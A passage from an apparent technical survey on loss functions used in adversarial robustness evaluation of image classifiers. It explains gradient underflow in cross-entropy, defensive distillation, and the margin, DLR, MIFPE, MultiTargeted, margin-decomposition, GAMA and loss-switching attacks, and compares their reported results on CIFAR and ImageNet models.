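Shrinking the rate makes ε settle, but only on the part of the boundary that the search has reached. In the opening section's example, the wrong class with the higher logit is 0.1 away and the other is only 0.05 away. FMN lowers the margin against the highest other logit, so it moves toward the first class. If those steps don't change the second class's logit relative to the true class's, the search will converge to 0.1, twice the true minimum. FAB compares the distances to all the classes and would choose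 the second, but on a nonlinear network those distances are estimates, so it can make the same mistake.

In an example from Pintor and colleagues, most of the attacks made the classifier label a CIFAR-10 ship as an aeroplane, while FMN happened to find a much smaller perturbation that made it label the ship as a dog. Restarts and runs towards several wrong classes help to keep an attack from settling on a more distant part of the decision boundary.

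Cinà and colleagues estimate the true minimum for each image by taking the smallest perturbation that any of their attacks found. This estimate is a tighter upper bound and a sensible reference for ranking attacks, but it doesn't account for any part of the decision boundary that every attack misses.

For small networks, verification software can compute the exact minimum perturbation. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) used it to check Carlini and Wagner's attack and found that the attack's perturbations were often within 6.6% to 13% of the minimum. Faster methods prove only a lower bound, which may be loose. In tests on small MNIST networks, *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports an L∞ case in which the best certified lower bound was less than half the true minimum. For networks too large to verify exactly, nobody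 can check whether attacks come as close to the minimum as they do on small networks.

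## Why cross-entropy can stall an attack, and losses built on logits

The loss guides the direction of an attack's search within the limits set by the budget schedule. Most early attacks used cross-entropy, the loss usually used to train networks. It works well against many models but very badly against a few. Its gradient can round to zero, and even an exact gradient can point towards a wrong class that the attack cannot reach.

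### The gradient of cross-entropy

Write zᵢ for the logit of class i, pᵢ for its probability after softmax, and y for the true class. The cross-entropy loss is

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + … + e^z_K).

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is the list of class probabilities with 1 subtracted from the true class's entry. Raising the logit of a wrong class i therefore increases the loss at a rate of pᵢ, and raising the true class's logit decreases it at a rate of 1 − p_y. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, with the first class true, the gradient is (−0.33, 0.24, 0.09).

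An attack needs the gradient with respect to the pixels. By the chain rule, and because the probabilities add up to 1, it is

∇L = Σ pᵢ(∇zᵢ − ∇z_y), summed over the wrong classes.

Each term in the gradient is the direction that closes the gap between the true class and one wrong class, weighted by that wrong class's probability. The weights sum to 1 − p_y, so the gradient shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident in the true class.

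### When the gradient rounds to zero

A small gradient is harmless to an attack that takes sign steps, until it becomes too small for the computer to store.

If the logits are 120, 0 and 0 and the first class is the true one, each wrong class has a probability of about e⁻¹²⁰, or 10⁻⁵². The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores both probabilities as zero and p_y as exactly 1. Then p_y − 1 is also zero, which makes the whole gradient zero. The sign of zero is zero, so no pixel changes in this step or any later one.

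Rounding can give the gradient the wrong direction well before it makes the gradient zero. Near 1, 32-bit numbers are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so p_y rounds to 1 when the true class's logit leads by about 17. The wrong classes' probabilities stay above zero until the lead passes 100. Between those two leads, the computed gradient keeps the term that raises the wrong logits but loses the term that lowers the true one. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the leading wrong logit by 1 and the true logit by 2. The attack should darken that pixel, but the rounded gradient has the wrong sign, so the attack brightens it. In 16-bit arithmetic, the smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a lead of about 17 makes the whole gradient zero.

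*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of adversarial attacks in voting, found zero gradients at the softmax layer during PGD and traced them to PyTorch's limited arithmetic precision. Croce and Hein showed the effect by dividing a CIFAR-10 model's logits by 10, 100 and 1,000, which cannot change any predicted label. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD had almost no effect. Rescaling the logits made the attack much stronger. In their main tests, the model's accuracy was 81.3% without an attack, 78.9% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, and about 40% under Auto-PGD with a loss that uses the logits directly.

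### How defensive distillation hid the gradient

Defensive distillation produced the same failure, apparently without its designers intending it. It uses a softmax with a temperature T, which divides every logit by T before computing the probabilities. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a network with a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for each training image.
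3. Train a second network of the same shape on those probabilities, at the same temperature.
4. Use the second network with the temperature set back to 1.

During training, the second network has to produce logits about T times larger to make up for the division. Step 4 removes the division, but the logits stay large. Carlini and Wagner found that a temperature of 100 raised the mean L1 norm of the logits from 5.8 to 482. Most wrong-class probabilities then rounded to zero, and so did the gradients. In the same tests on MNIST, attacks succeeded 91% of the time at a temperature of 1, 24% at 5, and 0.5% at 100, which is the rate mentioned earlier.

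Carlini and Wagner's attacks avoided this failure by using logits. For random target classes, distillation raised the mean L∞ perturbation from 0.16 to 0.18 on MNIST and from 0.013 to 0.023 on CIFAR-10. They describe the L∞ attack as performing about equally well with and without distillation, which is fair for MNIST. But the CIFAR-10 perturbations grew by about three quarters, so the defence may have had some effect there.

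Dividing the logits by T before the softmax also restores the gradient. Carlini and Wagner note that this fixes the attack of Szegedy and colleagues but not FGSM, and could not explain why FGSM still fails.

### Pulled towards too many classes

Even in exact arithmetic, cross-entropy can also move a pixel the wrong way, because its gradient weights every class by its probability instead of considering only the closest rival. Suppose the true class has a logit of 5, its closest rival has 4, and twenty other classes have 2 each. The rival's probability is 16%, and the twenty others have 42% between them. Suppose also that brightening one pixel raises the rival's logit, lowers the logits of the twenty others at the same rate, and leaves the true class's logit unchanged. The attack should brighten the pixel, because the rival is only 1 behind the true class. But the slope of cross-entropy is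 0.16 − 0.42, or about −0.27, so a sign step darkens it. This lowers the rival's logit and slightly raises the logits of the twenty classes that were 3 behind.

*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) argues that this spread lets the search explore several classes but makes it hard to concentrate on the best one.

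Even an attack that maximises cross-entropy perfectly could miss an image that fools the classifier. Suppose the budget allows only two images, with class probabilities of (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) and (0.45, 0.55, 0), where the true class is listed first. The first image has the higher cross-entropy, 1.08 against 0.80, but only the second is misclassified. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call a loss inconsistent if an attack can reach its optimum and still fail. They found this problem in many evaluations of defences.

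Training can spread the cross-entropy gradient more evenly across the wrong classes. Label smoothing trains a network to give the true class less than full probability and share the rest among the other classes. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) combined it with adversarial training on single-step attacks that started from a large random change. Without smoothing, 20 steps of PGD reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to about zero. With heavy smoothing, accuracy under the same attack was around 75%. The researchers consider this false robustness and blame a loss surface that is flat around the training images. The spread of the gradient may also contribute. A network that matched the smoothed labels would give the true class 25% and each of the nine others about 8%, so cross-entropy would push the attack towards all nine equally.

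Multiplying the logits by a large number concentrates almost all the wrong-class probability on the leading rival. The cross-entropy gradient of a very confident network is therefore directed mainly at that rival, but it may round to zero. An unconfident network gives a large gradient that is spread over several wrong classes.

### The margin loss and the difference-of-logits ratio

The margin loss avoids both problems by leaving out the softmax:

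margin loss = (highest wrong logit) − z_y.

This is the margin with its sign reversed, so an attack maximises it. *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (2022) derives its gradient with respect to the logits, which is +1 for the leading wrong class, −1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. These values are the same whether the true class leads by 1 or by 120. The loss is also consistent, meaning that it is positive exactly when the image is misclassified, so its maximum within the budget is positive if an adversarial image exists there.

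The margin loss still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein warn that a defence could in principle shrink the logits so far that this gradient rounds to zero as well. They proposed the difference-of-logits ratio, or DLR, which doesn't depend on scale:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit).

For logits of 12, 8 and 2, with the first class true, DLR is −(12 − 8)/(12 − 2) = −0.4. Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives −400/1,000, also −0.4. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change DLR either. DLR is between −1 and 0 when the classifier is right and positive when it is wrong.

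The denominator also makes the loss depend on a third class. At logits of 12, 8 and 2, the gradient of DLR is (−0.06, +0.10, −0.04), so the attack lowers the true class's logit, raises the rival's and lowers the third. Croce and Hein intended this, since the ratio is highest when the top two logits are nearly equal and the third is much lower, which should bring the image closer to a change of label.

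DLR can also improve while the attack gets further from success, because it depends on the third-largest logit. If the logits change from (12, 8, 2) to (12, 7, −13), where the first belongs to the true class, DLR improves from −0.4 to −5/25 = −0.2, although the margin has widened from 4 to 5. The improvement comes only from pushing an irrelevant class further down. When the two strongest rivals are tied, as in (12, 8, 8) and (12, 11.9, 11.9), DLR is −1, its worst possible value, even though the second image is almost misclassified. At such a tie, the gradient raises one rival and lowers the other but does nothing to lower the true class. DLR also needs at least three classes.

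### Rescaling before the softmax

Another remedy is to divide the logits by the gap between the highest two before computing cross-entropy. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes this loss, MIFPE, which comes from earlier work on floating-point errors. Logits of (120, 0, 0) become (1, 0, 0), with probabilities of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. The computation treats the gap as a constant, so the division rescales the logits without adding a gradient of its own.

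MIFPE also changes the gradient's direction. Dividing the logits (12, 8, 2) by 4, the gap between the two largest, gives (3, 2, 0.5) and raises the third class's share of the wrong-class probability from 0.2% to 18%. Far from the decision boundary, several wrong classes can therefore influence the gradient. Close to the boundary, where the gap is below 1, the division enlarges the logits and the gradient depends mostly on the highest-scoring wrong class.

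The choice of 1 for the rescaled gap was empirical. Yu and colleagues derived a bound on the relative rounding error and chose the gap t that minimises it, calling the resulting loss T-MIFPE. They report that it beat cross-entropy, the margin, DLR and MIFPE on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Its advantage over MIFPE more likely comes from how the loss weights the classes than from reduced rounding error. With two classes, their formula gives a best gap of about 1.28, which lowers the bound by only about 3%. With nine equally placed rivals, the best gap is about 2.1 and the bound falls by 30%. Both reductions are tiny next to the many orders of magnitude that MIFPE already recovers.

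### The test of seven objectives

Carlini and Wagner chose the logit margin after comparing seven versions of f in the penalty objective ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ). They used the L2 norm, so the comparison does not directly cover their L∞ attack, which uses a shrinking threshold. They tested 1,000 MNIST instances, and the objectives ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10. For each instance, they ran 20 steps of binary search over c, with 10,000 gradient steps for each value.

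The attacks were targeted. In the table, P is the target's probability, and the distortions are mean L2 norms over successful attacks only:

| Objective | Random target | Success | Hardest target | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁: cross-entropy for the target | 4.35 | 100% | 7.76 | 100% |
| f₂: highest other probability minus P, or 0 if negative | 3.22 | 44% | 2.93 | 18% |
| f₃: a smoothed f₂ | 3.47 | 44% | 3.09 | 17% |
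| f₄: 0.5 minus P, or 0 if negative | 4.03 | 55% | 3.55 | 24% |
| f₅: a logarithm of P | 3.58 | 100% | 6.42 | 100% |
| f₆: highest other logit minus the target's, or 0 if negative | 3.47 | 100% | 6.03 | 100% |
| f₇: a smoothed f₆ | 3.53 | 100% | 6.20 | 100% |

The low figures for f₂ and f₃ are misleading, because those objectives succeeded only on the easier images. Among the four that always succeeded, f₆ gave the smallest perturbations.

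Carlini and Wagner report a threefold difference in quality between the best objective and the worst, and name cross-entropy as the worst. Their results support the size of the difference but not the ranking. For the easiest target classes, the mean distortion ranged from 1.94 with f₆ to 5.01 with f₄, while cross-entropy gave 2.46 and never failed. The objectives that clearly performed worst were f₂, f₃ and f₄, which use probabilities without a logarithm.

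They argue that no single c suits the whole search. The target's logit rises roughly linearly between the original image and the adversarial one, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve. Near the original image the curve is almost flat, and c has to be enormous for the search to move at all. Where the curve is steeper, the same c drives the search quickly towards the target and does little to keep the perturbation small. They measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, a ratio of about half a million. With f₄, the average c was 10⁶.

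This explanation fits f₄ well but is doubtful for cross-entropy, to which they also apply it. The slope of −log P with respect to the target's logit is −(1 − P), which is close to −1 when the target is unlikely. Targeted cross-entropy therefore has a strong gradient at the start, which would explain why it never failed. Its perturbations may be larger because cross-entropy keeps falling as confidence rises, even after the label changes, whereas f₆ falls to zero and leaves only the distance to minimise.

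The result for f₅ is another reason to doubt the test's evidence against cross-entropy. The printed formula, −log(2P − 2), takes the logarithm of a negative number. If Carlini and Wagner meant −log(2P), then f₅ differs from cross-entropy only by a constant, so the two have the same gradient. Yet f₅ did almost as well as f₆. The test is therefore strong evidence against using plain probabilities in a penalty attack, but fairly weak evidence against cross-entropy.

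### Why a margin between probabilities can still work

The probability-margin loss of Xie and colleagues is

(highest wrong probability) − p_y,

the untargeted counterpart of f₂, which failed on more than half of Carlini and Wagner's random targets. It does much better in PGD because sign steps don't depend on the size of the gradient and there is no c to balance.

Xie and colleagues consider the loss defined as the leading wrong class's probability minus the true class's probability, p_y. They show that its gradient is a weighted sum of the gradient of untargeted cross-entropy, weighted by p_y, and the gradient that raises the log-probability of the leading wrong class, weighted by that class's probability. Adding the two gradients with equal weights gives the gradient of the logit margin loss.

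The differences in aim are visible on the logits (2, 1, 0), after scaling each gradient so that the true class's entry is −1:

| Loss | True class | Leading rival | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −1 | +0.73 | +0.27 |
| Probability margin | −1 | +0.90 | +0.10 |
| Margin | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| DLR | −1 | +2 | −1 |

The probability margin falls between cross-entropy and the logit margin because it mostly raises the leading rival but gives other classes some weight. But it has the same rounding problem as cross-entropy. At logits of (120, 0, 0), every entry of its gradient is zero in 32-bit arithmetic. An evaluator who suspects very large logits should rescale them first or use the logit margin.

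### How much the choice matters

According to Tramèr and colleagues, the choice between cross-entropy and the margin changes the result by a few percentage points or less for most models. They were therefore suspicious when a paper proposing a detector of adversarial images reported that, at a budget of 0.1, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and more than 32% with the margin.

The gap arose because the paper's code left out the sign step, so each pixel moved in proportion to its gradient. When a classifier is confident, the norm of the cross-entropy gradient is often 10⁻⁵ or lower, but near the decision boundary it can be as large as 1. The margin's gradient usually varies by no more than a factor of ten. The cross-entropy attack therefore barely changed many images. The sign step would probably have removed most of the gap, so the case is stronger evidence that steps need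 to be normalised than that one loss is better than the other.

Another defence in their study combined several networks through an error-correcting code. It kept nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image uniform grey, so the attack had to be failing. The defence applied a sigmoid, a logarithm, a softmax and a second logarithm in turn, which made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary steps and switched to the margin loss. This cut accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from the originally reported 57% to below 20%, and further runs brought it under 5%.

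Rescaling the logits is not always enough. In a third defence, the top logit was near 0 and the others near −200, much as in a distilled network. Dividing the logits by a large constant lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. A loss built on the distances that the classifier used to assign labels lowered accuracy to less than 0.5%.

These effects vary widely between models, which an average can hide. In Croce and Hein's tests of Auto-PGD on 43 models, switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss lowered average robust accuracy by about 4.5 points, and switching to DLR lowered it by one more point. Three models account for about three quarters of the gap between cross-entropy and the margin loss, and the average gap across the other 40 is about 1.2 points. On one of the three, robust accuracy was 85.6% with cross-entropy and below 1% with either of the other losses. The margin loss was up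 to 21 points worse than DLR on some models and never more than 5 points better.

Cross-entropy can still be useful against randomised defences, whose output varies from run to run. Croce and Hein found it stronger than DLR in all nine of their tests on such defences. An image that is barely misclassified on one run may get the right label on the next. Cross-entropy keeps lowering the true class's probability after the image is misclassified, so the wrong label is more likely to last.

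Xie and colleagues compared the losses on 29 of the most robust models on a public leaderboard. They used a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet, with 100 steps of PGD. Averaging their results by dataset gives these robust accuracies, where lower means a stronger attack:

| Loss | CIFAR-10, 10 models | CIFAR-100, 8 models | ImageNet, 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.5% | 41.1% | 56.7% |
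| DLR | 68.6% | 38.4% | 56.3% |
| Margin | 68.6% | 38.2% | 55.6% |
| Probability margin | 68.3% | 37.7% | 54.3% |
| MIFPE | 67.7% | 37.1% | 54.2% |

The probability margin beat the best of cross-entropy, DLR and the margin loss on every model, by 0.03 to 1.56 points. The gain was largest on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes over which to spread the gradient. DLR did worse than cross-entropy on 8 of the 11 models there.

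Xie and colleagues leave MIFPE out of that comparison, but in their other results it beat the probability margin on 28 of the 29 models, usually by about half a point. The exception was an ImageNet model listed as "Mixing", which kept 62.5% accuracy under MIFPE, 59.2% under the probability margin and 67.6% under cross-entropy. MIFPE was the strongest loss on average, but an evaluator who relied on it alone would have overstated that model's robustness by at least three points.

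## Losses that change target or form during the attack

An attack with a fixed loss can get stuck at the same points in every run. Restarts and larger budgets can help it avoid some of them. Several attacks instead change the loss, either by targeting a different wrong class in each run or by switching losses partway through a run. Most of these attacks also use extra runs, larger steps or unusual starting points, so their gains may not all come from changing the loss.

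### One run for each wrong class

The margin loss always pushes towards whichever wrong class has the highest logit at the moment. If the budget is too small to reach that class, the search may end in the wrong corner of the box while another class was within reach. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, proposed an attack called MultiTargeted, which gives each run a single wrong class t and maximises

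Lₜ = zₜ − z_y,

where z_y is the true class's logit. It works as follows:

1. Choose a wrong class t.
2. Start from a random point in the box and run PGD on Lₜ.
3. Do the same for every other wrong class.
4. Repeat the whole cycle from new random points as often as the computation allows.

Any misclassification counts as a success, whichever class the run was aiming at.

The two-pixel classifier whose search got stuck at (1, 1) shows the benefit. Its margin, 0.5 − 0.3a − 0.2·|b − 1.15a + 0.2|, is exactly what a linear classifier with two wrong classes would have if the logit differences were

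z₁ − z_y = −0.46 + 0.07a + 0.2b,

z₂ − z_y = −0.54 + 0.53a − 0.2b.

Class 1 is the highest-scoring wrong class at the original image, so an attack using the margin loss moves toward (1, 1). Class 1 is still 0.19 behind the true class there, and it gets no closer anywhere in the box. A run that targets class 2 lowers b from the first step and, within the same budget, reaches an adversarial image at (1, −1), where class 2 is 0.19 ahead of the true class.

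For a linear classifier, running PGD once per wrong class always finds the highest margin loss in the box, given enough steps. Each logit difference has the same gradient everywhere, so PGD reaches its maximum from any starting point, and the largest of these maxima is the highest margin loss. The margin loss is the maximum of several linear functions, so it can have several peaks, and which one PGD reaches when maximizing it directly depends on the starting point. Gowal and colleagues prove the guarantee for linear classifiers and any convex set of permitted images, which includes the L∞ box. The guarantee also covers a network that is linear throughout the box.

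A test on a million random linear classifiers, each with one input value and three classes, measured how often a single untargeted loss fails. With two random starts, matching MultiTargeted's two runs, untargeted PGD succeeded in 96.2% of the cases where success was possible, and in 92.4% of those where only one of the two wrong classes was reachable. Its success rate falls when fewer wrong classes are reachable, as is the case on a robust model.

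### What the separate targets cost

Gowal and colleagues tested MultiTargeted on a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, an adversarial training method that balances ordinary accuracy against robustness. At ε = 0.031, just under 8/255, the attack lowered accuracy to 53.07%. It used 20 random starts for each of the nine wrong classes and 1,000 steps per run, or 180,000 steps per image. Untargeted PGD with 180 restarts of 1,000 steps each lowered accuracy to 53.70%.

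Extra runs therefore don't explain the 0.63-point difference. Better tuning doesn't explain it either, since the researchers searched for PGD's best optimiser, step size and loss but used one fixed setting for MultiTargeted.

On MNIST, however, untargeted PGD was slightly stronger than MultiTargeted. With a budget of 0.3 and 1.8 million steps per image, PGD lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network to 88.21%, and MultiTargeted lowered it to 88.43%. The network's gradients vary greatly within the box, so the network is far from linear and the guarantee doesn't apply. Each logit difference can then have points where the attack gets stuck, and MultiTargeted has only a ninth as many random starts for each class as PGD has for its one loss.

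One cycle takes a run for each wrong class, which means 9 runs on CIFAR-10, 99 on CIFAR-100 and 999 on ImageNet. Gowal and colleagues shorten it by targeting only the wrong classes with the highest logits. With two targets, the attack beat untargeted PGD with the same number of steps on three of four CIFAR-10 networks, and on all three ImageNet networks at a budget of 16/255. The shorter cycle can fail on an image that can only be pushed into a lower-ranked class.

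In the ImageNet tests, a network with added denoising layers looked more robust than a standard one under untargeted PGD, but the two were about equally robust under MultiTargeted.

### Following one logit first

An attack that targets the right class may still fail if the true class's logit dominates the gradient. Suppose that brightening a pixel lowers the true class's logit steeply at first, but the effect soon levels off. Darkening it raises the rival's logit, slowly at first but eventually enough to change the label. The margin loss adds the two slopes, so the attack follows the steeper one, brightens the pixel and gets stuck. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Imbalanced Gradients* and designed margin decomposition, an attack that follows one logit at a time before combining them.

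With z_max for the highest wrong logit, each run of 100 steps has two stages:

1. For 20 steps, maximise z_max alone or −z_y alone, alternating between the two from one restart to the next.
2. For 80 steps, maximise the full margin loss, z_max − z_y.

Each run begins at a random point. The step size starts at 2ε in both stages and falls to zero along a cosine curve.

Ma and colleagues attacked 17 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models at a budget of 8/255. Their attack was stronger than the other untargeted attacks on every model, and by more than two points on six. These are robust accuracies for three of those six and for TRADES. The attacks in the last three columns give each wrong class its own run:

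| Model | PGD, 5 restarts | Margin decomposition | MultiTargeted | Auto-PGD with DLR, per class | Margin decomposition, per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.1% | 45.1% | 66.3% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Feature scattering | 69.4% | 42.2% | 43.4% | 37.3% | 36.7% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.6% | 39.9% | 48.4% | 35.9% | 34.9% |
| TRADES | 55.0% | 52.7% | 52.6% | 52.5% | 52.5% |

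Extra runs don't explain the gap between PGD and margin decomposition. Ma and colleagues ran PGD on 1,000 images with 100 restarts of 400 steps each, and the adversarial-interpolation model still kept 70.7% accuracy.

Step size may explain part of margin decomposition's advantage, though. In these tests, PGD and MultiTargeted moved each pixel by 0.8/255 per step, while margin decomposition began with steps of 16/255, or 2ε. Auto-PGD also begins with steps of 2ε, and with a run for each class it did almost as well as margin decomposition. The two were within 0.06 points of each other on 13 of the 17 models, and the largest gain from decomposition was 1.5 points. None of the ablations uses the full margin loss throughout with the large steps, which would have separated the effect of decomposition from that of step size.

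Some evidence suggests that the loss itself matters. With 20 steps of ε/4, PGD on z_max alone beat PGD on the full margin on all four models with the most imbalanced gradients. The order of the stages matters less. Reversing them on the adversarial-interpolation model raised robust accuracy from 45.1% to 47.1%, still far below PGD's 73.1%.

Label smoothing is one cause of the imbalance. When Ma and colleagues added it to standard adversarial training, robust accuracy rose from 45.3% to 51.2% under PGD but fell from 44.7% to 44.5% under margin decomposition. The apparent improvement was therefore an artefact of PGD, the weaker attack.

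### A term that fades

The attack of Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, tries to choose a better direction at the beginning of a run. It is called GAMA, for Guided Adversarial Margin Attack, and it maximises

L = (highest wrong probability) − p_y + λ‖p − p⁰‖₂²,

where p is the current list of class probabilities and p⁰ is the list at the start. The first part is the probability margin. The second rewards any change in the probabilities, whichever class gains. The attack proceeds as follows:

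1. Move every pixel up or down by ε at random, which puts the image at a random corner of the box.
2. Take sign steps on L with λ starting at 50 and falling evenly to zero over the first 25 steps.
3. Continue on the probability margin alone until step 100.

The step size is 2ε at first, and drops tenfold at step 60 and again at step 85.

The extra term favours classes whose probability has already risen. Suppose the probabilities start at (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), with the true class first, and are (0.60, 0.22, 0.18) after five steps. The probability margin gives the three classes' gradients weights of −1, +1 and 0. If λ is now 40, the extra term adds 80 times each class's change in probability, or −8, +1.6 and +6.4, for totals of −9, +2.6 and +6.4. The attack now pushes mainly towards the third class, whose probability is rising fastest, although the second class is still more probable than the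 third.

In a single run of 100 steps, GAMA was stronger than PGD, untargeted Auto-PGD and FAB on all ten CIFAR-10 models that Sriramanan and colleagues tested. They also took the attack apart on the TRADES model at ε = 0.031, with 100 steps per run:

| Attack | One run | Five restarts |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 55.61% | 55.27% |
| PGD, logit margin | 54.19% | 54.07% |
| PGD, probability margin | 53.94% | 53.80% |
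| PGD, probability margin and extra term | 53.73% | 53.54% |
| GAMA | 53.29% | 53.17% |

In one run, GAMA leads cross-entropy by 2.32 points. The probability margin, which is a fixed loss, accounts for 1.67 of those points, and the extra term adds 0.21. The remaining 0.44 seems to come from starting at a random corner, although the paper's description does not make fully clear how the last two rows of the table differ. Five restarts take five times as many steps and gain between 0.12 and 0.34 points.

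A second ablation isolates the effect of fading λ more cleanly. On a ResNet-18 that Sriramanan and colleagues had trained with a similar extra term, robust accuracy was 48.4% with λ at zero throughout, 47.8% when λ faded over 25 steps, and 50.6% when it faded over all 100. So the term strengthens the attack slightly if it fades early, but weakens it if it fades over the whole attack.

### Switching between whole losses

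A simpler scheme is to run PGD on one standard loss and then continue on another. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, divide T steps into K equal stages:

L = L₁ for the first T/K steps, L₂ for the next T/K, and so on up to L_K.

Each stage starts from the image the previous stage produced. With 100 steps and two losses, the attack might use cross-entropy for 50 steps and the margin loss for the other 50.

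Their synthetic example is a linear classifier with two inputs, u and v, and logits

z₁ = 0.3u − 0.3v, z₂ = u − 0.01v, z₃ = −0.25u + 0.75v.

Antoniou and colleagues give an example in which the input is (−0.45, −0.8), the true class is class 1, and the budget limits the L2 norm of the perturbation. Class 2 scores 0.55 below class 1 and class 3 scores 0.59 below it, but the attack can close the gap to class 3 faster. They report that PGD with the margin loss gets stuck at a single point, while PGD with cross-entropy succeeds. Switching from the margin loss to cross-entropy halfway through the run also succeeds.

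The printed numbers can't be quite right, because with the stated budget of 0.4 class 3 never gets closer than 0.12. With a budget of 0.52, the same classifier makes a better case for switching:

- The margin loss heads for class 2 and stops with that class 0.15 behind.
- Cross-entropy turns towards class 3, but it still gives some weight to class 2 and stops 0.03 short.
- Cross-entropy followed by the margin loss ends with class 3 ahead by 0.02.

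Here both single losses fail and the combination succeeds. (MultiTargeted would also succeed, since the classifier is linear.)

Antoniou and colleagues tested switching losses during the attack on 25 robust models, with budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Each attack started from the original image and took 100 steps of ε/4, without restarts. Cross-entropy followed by the margin beat the better of the two single losses on every model, by an average of 1.05 points on CIFAR-10, about 0.8 on CIFAR-100 and 2.1 on ImageNet. Switching from the margin to DLR gained nothing, presumably because the two are similar. Starting with cross-entropy was better than ending with it on all 15 CIFAR-10 models, by about 0.4 points on average.

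The most useful ablation keeps the total at 100 steps and changes only how the attack combines the two losses. Averaging the published results for the 15 CIFAR-10 models gives:

| How the 100 steps are used | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Better single loss for each model | 56.9% |
| Better of two weighted sums of the losses | 56.7% |
| Separate runs of 50 steps on each loss | 56.1% |
| One run that switches after 50 steps | 55.8% |

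About three quarters of the gain remains when each loss has its own run from the original image, so most of the benefit comes from trying two different losses. Each loss fools the model on some images that the other misses. Starting the second loss where the first one stopped accounts for the remaining quarter, or 0.28 points, and this improvement appears on all 15 models.

Antoniou and colleagues suggest that margin decomposition and GAMA may also work mainly because they switch losses. With matching step schedules and no restarts, their three-loss attack was stronger than GAMA on 11 of the 15 models and stronger than margin decomposition on 13. Its average lead over margin decomposition was 0.12 points. Replacing the three-loss attack's constant step with margin decomposition's schedule lowered robust accuracy by 0.15 points, slightly more than that lead. The suggestion is plausible for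 these models, but they include none of the six on which margin decomposition had its largest gains, so imbalanced gradients could still explain those gains.

### A hundred steps against 180,000

The TRADES model appears in several of these papers at the same budget, 0.031, which allows a rough comparison across them:

| Attack | Steps per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 100 | 55.61% |
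| PGD, cross-entropy, 5 restarts | 500 | 55.27% |
| Tuned PGD, 180 restarts | 180,000 | 53.70% |
| Cross-entropy, then margin | 100 | 53.45% |
| GAMA | 100 | 53.29% |
| GAMA, 5 restarts | 500 | 53.17% |
| MultiTargeted | 180,000 | 53.07% |

The attacks use different step sizes and starting points, so small differences in their results mean little. Still, a single 100-step run with a changing loss did better than 180,000 steps of well-tuned PGD with a fixed loss. Restarts seem to be a poor substitute for a second loss on this model. They also add little once the loss changes. MultiTargeted used 1,800 times as many steps as a single GAMA run and gained only 0.22 points.

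### Noise and a second model

Adding random noise to the loss is another way to vary the direction of the search. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) noticed that untargeted attacks tend to push images towards only a few classes. Their loss, Jitter, divides the logits by the largest absolute logit, multiplies them by 10 and applies the softmax. It then adds new random noise to the result at every step and maximises the L2 distance between this noisy output and the one-hot label. Once an image is misclassified, the loss also rewards a smaller perturbation.

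In 100-step Auto-PGD attacks at 8/255 on 19 CIFAR-10 models, the Jitter loss beat cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR on every model, with a median lead of 0.5 points over the next best. It also beat DLR on every model when DLR had five restarts of 200 steps, ten times the computation.

The largest gain was on a model with logits close to zero. Its accuracy fell from 52.3% under cross-entropy to 18.3% with rescaling alone, and to 7.5% with the complete loss. The noise caused nearly all of that last drop, but most of the total drop came from the rescaling, which needs no change during the attack. Schwinn and colleagues also used 100 images to tune the amount of noise for each model.

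Naseer and colleagues designed G-PGA for models with masked gradients, such as the label-smoothed networks described earlier. The attack uses a second network as a guide. One part of its loss steers the attacked model's outputs in the adversarial direction found on the second network, and the other uses the second network's logits to rescale the attacked model's logits before computing cross-entropy. Copying a perturbation made for the second network works less well, because part of it is specific to that network's weights. G-PGA needs no random restarts, but in addition to a new loss it requires a suitable second network with usable gradients.

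### A cross-entropy start for DLR

Targeted Auto-PGD, which runs DLR towards several wrong classes in turn, is very effective but slow. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, tried to match it with a single untargeted attack. Auto-PGD computes one gradient before its main loop. In their basic version, Variant A, that gradient comes from cross-entropy, and everything afterwards uses DLR. The first gradient largely decides where the DLR search begins, because Auto-PGD's first step is as wide as the L∞ box.

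Variant A+ adds a few steps before the standard DLR search. At each of them, it takes the class with the tenth-highest logit as t and maximises

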